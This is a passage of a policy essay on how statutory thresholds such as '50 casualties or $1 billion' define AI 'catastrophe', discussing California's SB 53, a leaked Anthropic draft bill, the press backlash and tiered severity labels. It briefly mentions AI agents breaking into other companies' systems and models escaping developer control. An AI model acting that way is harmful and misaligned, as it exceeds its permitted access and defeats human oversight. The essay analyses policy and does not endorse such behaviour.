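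One of Haslam's examples is the official definition of trauma. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual described a traumatic event as generally outside the range of usual human experience. The 1994 edition dropped that condition, and many people now use "trauma" for quite common misfortunes. But it is hard to tell whether the manual changed how people spoke or psychiatrists were following a change already under way. Haslam also thought creep could do good by helping people take seriously harms they once ignored. His evidence does not show that using "trauma" for milder events makes people care less about the victims of war.

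None of this research tests whether a definition in a statute changes how the public talks. Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing some people a news story explaining that the law counts 51 injuries as an AI catastrophe, showing others the same story without the definition, and asking both groups how worried they were by a scientist's warning of catastrophe. They could also check whether newspapers began to use "AI catastrophe" for smaller events after September 2025, but the results would be harder to interpret because AI itself changed so much over the same period.

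### Pressure cookers as weapons of mass destruction

American criminal law already applies the term "weapon of mass destruction" to fairly small weapons. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapons of comparable destructive effect. In 1994 Congress made it a federal crime to use a weapon of mass destruction and defined the term to include any "destructive device", which covers ordinary bombs, grenades and mines, and even a missile with more than a quarter of an ounce of explosive.

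Prosecutors use the law regularly. They charged Dzhokhar Tsarnaev with using a weapon of mass destruction after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, in which he and his brother set off two homemade pressure-cooker bombs. The charge matters because its penalties include death if the attack kills someone.

The definition does not seem to have changed ordinary speech much. In 2002 and 2003, about eight years after Congress passed the law, American politicians arguing about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction meant nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had plenty of bombs and grenades, but nobody seriously argued that these settled the question. The charge against Tsarnaev a decade later surprised many people, and news organizations had to explain it.

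This evidence is anecdotal, and the legal meaning did cause specialists some trouble. Seth Carus, a scholar at the National Defense University, collected dozens of official definitions of the phrase and recommended that the military stay close to the one from 1948. The parallel with AI is also imperfect. Presidents and journalists used "weapons of mass destruction" in the older sense almost daily, which probably kept that sense in use. The older sense also referred to a short list of weapons, and there is no such list for "catastrophe". Finally, "catastrophe" appears in the safety documents that AI companies must publish, so reporters will see its legal sense more often than they see the criminal code.

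A strong word can also have the opposite effect and make a small event sound worse. A prosecutor who charges someone who used a homemade bomb with using a weapon of mass destruction makes the bomb sound like a nuclear one. A company that reports a "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 might mean that its model could help thieves destroy a billion dollars of property, but readers might think everyone could die.

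### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft used the same figures, and its definition of catastrophic risk, which Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes, is nearly identical to California's. SB 53 uses that definition mostly to decide what companies must plan for, but Anthropic's draft also used the figures to limit when the government could stop a model.

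Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would check models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), no other federal department or agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

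Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

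The word "imminent" may limit the government more than the number 50 does. Evaluators might find that a model could help a novice build a contagious pathogen, when nobody is known to be trying. An outbreak could easily kill far more than 50 people, or even 5,000, so the casualty figure would not prevent the government from acting, but the developer could still argue that the danger was not imminent. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework on which Anthropic based the draft, had proposed a power to block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". That wording would cover the pathogen case much more clearly.

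Specialists concentrated on these procedures. Hashim mainly objected that evaluators would need no license, that the government would find it very hard to block a model, and that the draft bill would override state laws such as SB 53 without letting the Commerce Department strengthen the rules later. Hashim also praised its provisions on security and on failures to contain a model. Novara Media reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it an "absurdly high bar" to require officials to show that the danger was imminent and that nothing else could prevent it.

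Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied over the following weekend. He said the company would revise the parts about state law, and that the bar for blocking a model could not be so high that the government never used the power. He also said that Anthropic had taken the figures directly from California law, that they would not shield companies from liability, and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" (full reply reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

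### "50 Free Kills"

The wider public reaction was mostly about the number. *Anthropic Would Kill 50 Humans To Roll Out The Next AI Model* (Johnstone, 2026) reproduced a post on X, which had 295,000 views by then, complaining that Politico had buried the casualty figure in its fourth paragraph. Truthdig's headline, *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026), made the same accusation as Johnstone's title. TechSpot joked that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently weren't a problem. Reece (2026), a blogger, found it "weird to even put a number on this", but added that the world would be better if gun manufacturers had to meet a similar standard.

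Some of this criticism was unfair. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) explained that the draft covered harm a model might cause, so the government could act before anyone died. Even Civic Shout's *Tell Congress*, a petition against what it called a "50-Death AI Safety Gamble", conceded this point. Serious injuries would count as well as deaths, though many headlines mentioned only deaths. The best general defense came from Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026), which argued that setting a threshold for one government power does not imply that smaller harms are acceptable. Victims could still sue, for example.

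The critics were right, however, that if a law lets only one department suspend a model, and only above a certain level of risk, then no federal agency can suspend it below that level. Cimino said that the threshold would not restrict the government's other tools, but the ban on other agencies suspending models seems to do so. Anthropic's figure was much more of a limit on government action than the one in SB 53. Under SB 53, a company does not have to plan for an accident with 40 casualties, but the law does not stop another agency from dealing with the danger.

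Johnstone went further and wrote that the figures revealed the exact value AI companies place on human life. Taken literally, $1 billion divided by 50 people is $20 million each, more than the roughly $13 million that the US Department of Transportation uses when it weighs the cost of safety rules against the lives they would save. But the calculation means little, because the draft did not equate lives with money, and either kind of harm would have met the threshold on its own.

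### Too small to define, too large to permit

These critics thought that 50 casualties was far too many, while the trivialization argument is that it is too few to be called a "catastrophe". Both reactions make sense, because people compare the number with different things. Fifty looks tiny as a definition of catastrophe because people compare it with the Black Death, nuclear war and extinction. When 50 is the condition for stopping a dangerous product, they compare it with the number of deaths they expect a company to be allowed to cause, which is zero.

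The effect of lowering the number also depends on how the law uses it. According to Fortune (2026), an Illinois bill with similar figures, SB 3444, would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, and Anthropic opposed it.

| What the figure does | Example | Effect of lowering it |
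|---|---|---|
| Sets which risks companies must plan for | SB 53 | Companies plan for more kinds of accident |
| Limits when the government may block a model | Anthropic's draft | The government can block more models |
| Shields companies from liability for large disasters | Illinois SB 3444 | Companies escape liability for more disasters |

Research on moral judgment helps explain why the second use caused so much anger. In an experiment published in 2000, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator who had to choose between spending $1 million on a transplant for a dying boy and spending it on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought less of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even if he then saved the boy. They seemed to object to his weighing a life against money at all. A company that proposes how many casualties should trigger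 government intervention looks as though it has also weighed lives against money.

The October episode is a rough natural experiment because the same figures had been in California law for a year. Anthropic (2025) publicly endorsed SB 53 that September, and no one complained about the value of 50 lives at the hearing on the bill or in the main industry letter against it. But other things had changed besides the purpose of the figure. Anthropic had written the leaked bill itself and circulated it privately, and the leak came after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Mowshowitz argues that complaints about the thresholds were just as valid before, but that cases such as the Hugging Face breach have since shifted the balance of power toward people who want lower thresholds.

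The coverage gives the trivialization argument little support. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) did pass the legal meaning on to readers, which is the first step the argument needs. But the prominent critics did not complain that 50 casualties was too few to count as a catastrophe. Several articles also discussed human extinction without apparent difficulty. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) discussed both the bill and the possibility that AI would eradicate the human race in one paragraph. Writers can still use the word "extinction" when they mean it, and a statute that never uses that word is unlikely to weaken it.

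The reaction also suggests that raising the figure to preserve the force of the word "catastrophe" would be politically very difficult. A figure of 50 possible casualties produced headlines about free kills, so a legislator who proposed a million would have an even harder time, at least in a bill that limited when the government could act.

### Separate words for separate sizes

A law could instead keep the threshold and change the label. Legislators might call a harm "severe" above 50 casualties or $1 billion, "catastrophic" above some much higher figure, such as a million deaths, and "existential" if it would end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. Companies would still have to plan for everything they plan for now.

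Aviation regulators already attach different duties to different words for severity. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large airliners classes failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A hazardous failure must have a probability of no more than about one in ten million per flight hour, and a catastrophic one no more than about one in a billion. The words stay useful because an engineer has to do something different for each. AI developers cannot calculate probabilities like these, but a law could still require stronger evidence of safety or an outside review for the higher tiers.

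Labels that don't tell people what to do are less useful. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government introduced a terrorism alert system with five color-coded levels. In nine years the national level never fell to either of the two lowest levels, and the public had little idea what to do differently when it rose from yellow to orange. The government scrapped the system in 2011. Three tiers of AI risk could become similarly unhelpful if companies wrote "severe" in every report and nobody acted on it.

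Tiers based on the size of the harm would also be hard to apply to the risks that matter most. A developer that finds its model could help someone make a contagious pathogen can't know whether an outbreak would kill 60 people or a billion. Legislators would have to choose between using the most likely outcome and the worst plausible one, and companies would prefer the most likely. The top tier would be the hardest to apply because experts disagree widely about how likely extinction is.

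Keeping the word "catastrophic" may also have practical benefits. If the law covered "severe" harm instead, legislators might find it easier to add ordinary software accidents, as critics of mission creep fear. And unless New York and Illinois made the same change, companies would have to describe the same risk as severe in one state and catastrophic in another.

A simpler reform would keep the statutory term but require large developers to describe the worst outcome they considered for each kind of risk and to say whether people could recover from it. SB 53 lets them summarize their assessments of "catastrophic risk" without distinguishing a billion-dollar theft from the deaths of everyone on Earth. Schubert, Caviola and Faber's results suggest that asking about recovery would be especially useful.

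None of these changes in wording would have spared Anthropic a week of bad press. A bill that let the government block a model only at an imminent risk of "severe" harm to more than 50 people would have attracted much the same headlines, because critics were asking what would happen if a model put 49 people at risk.
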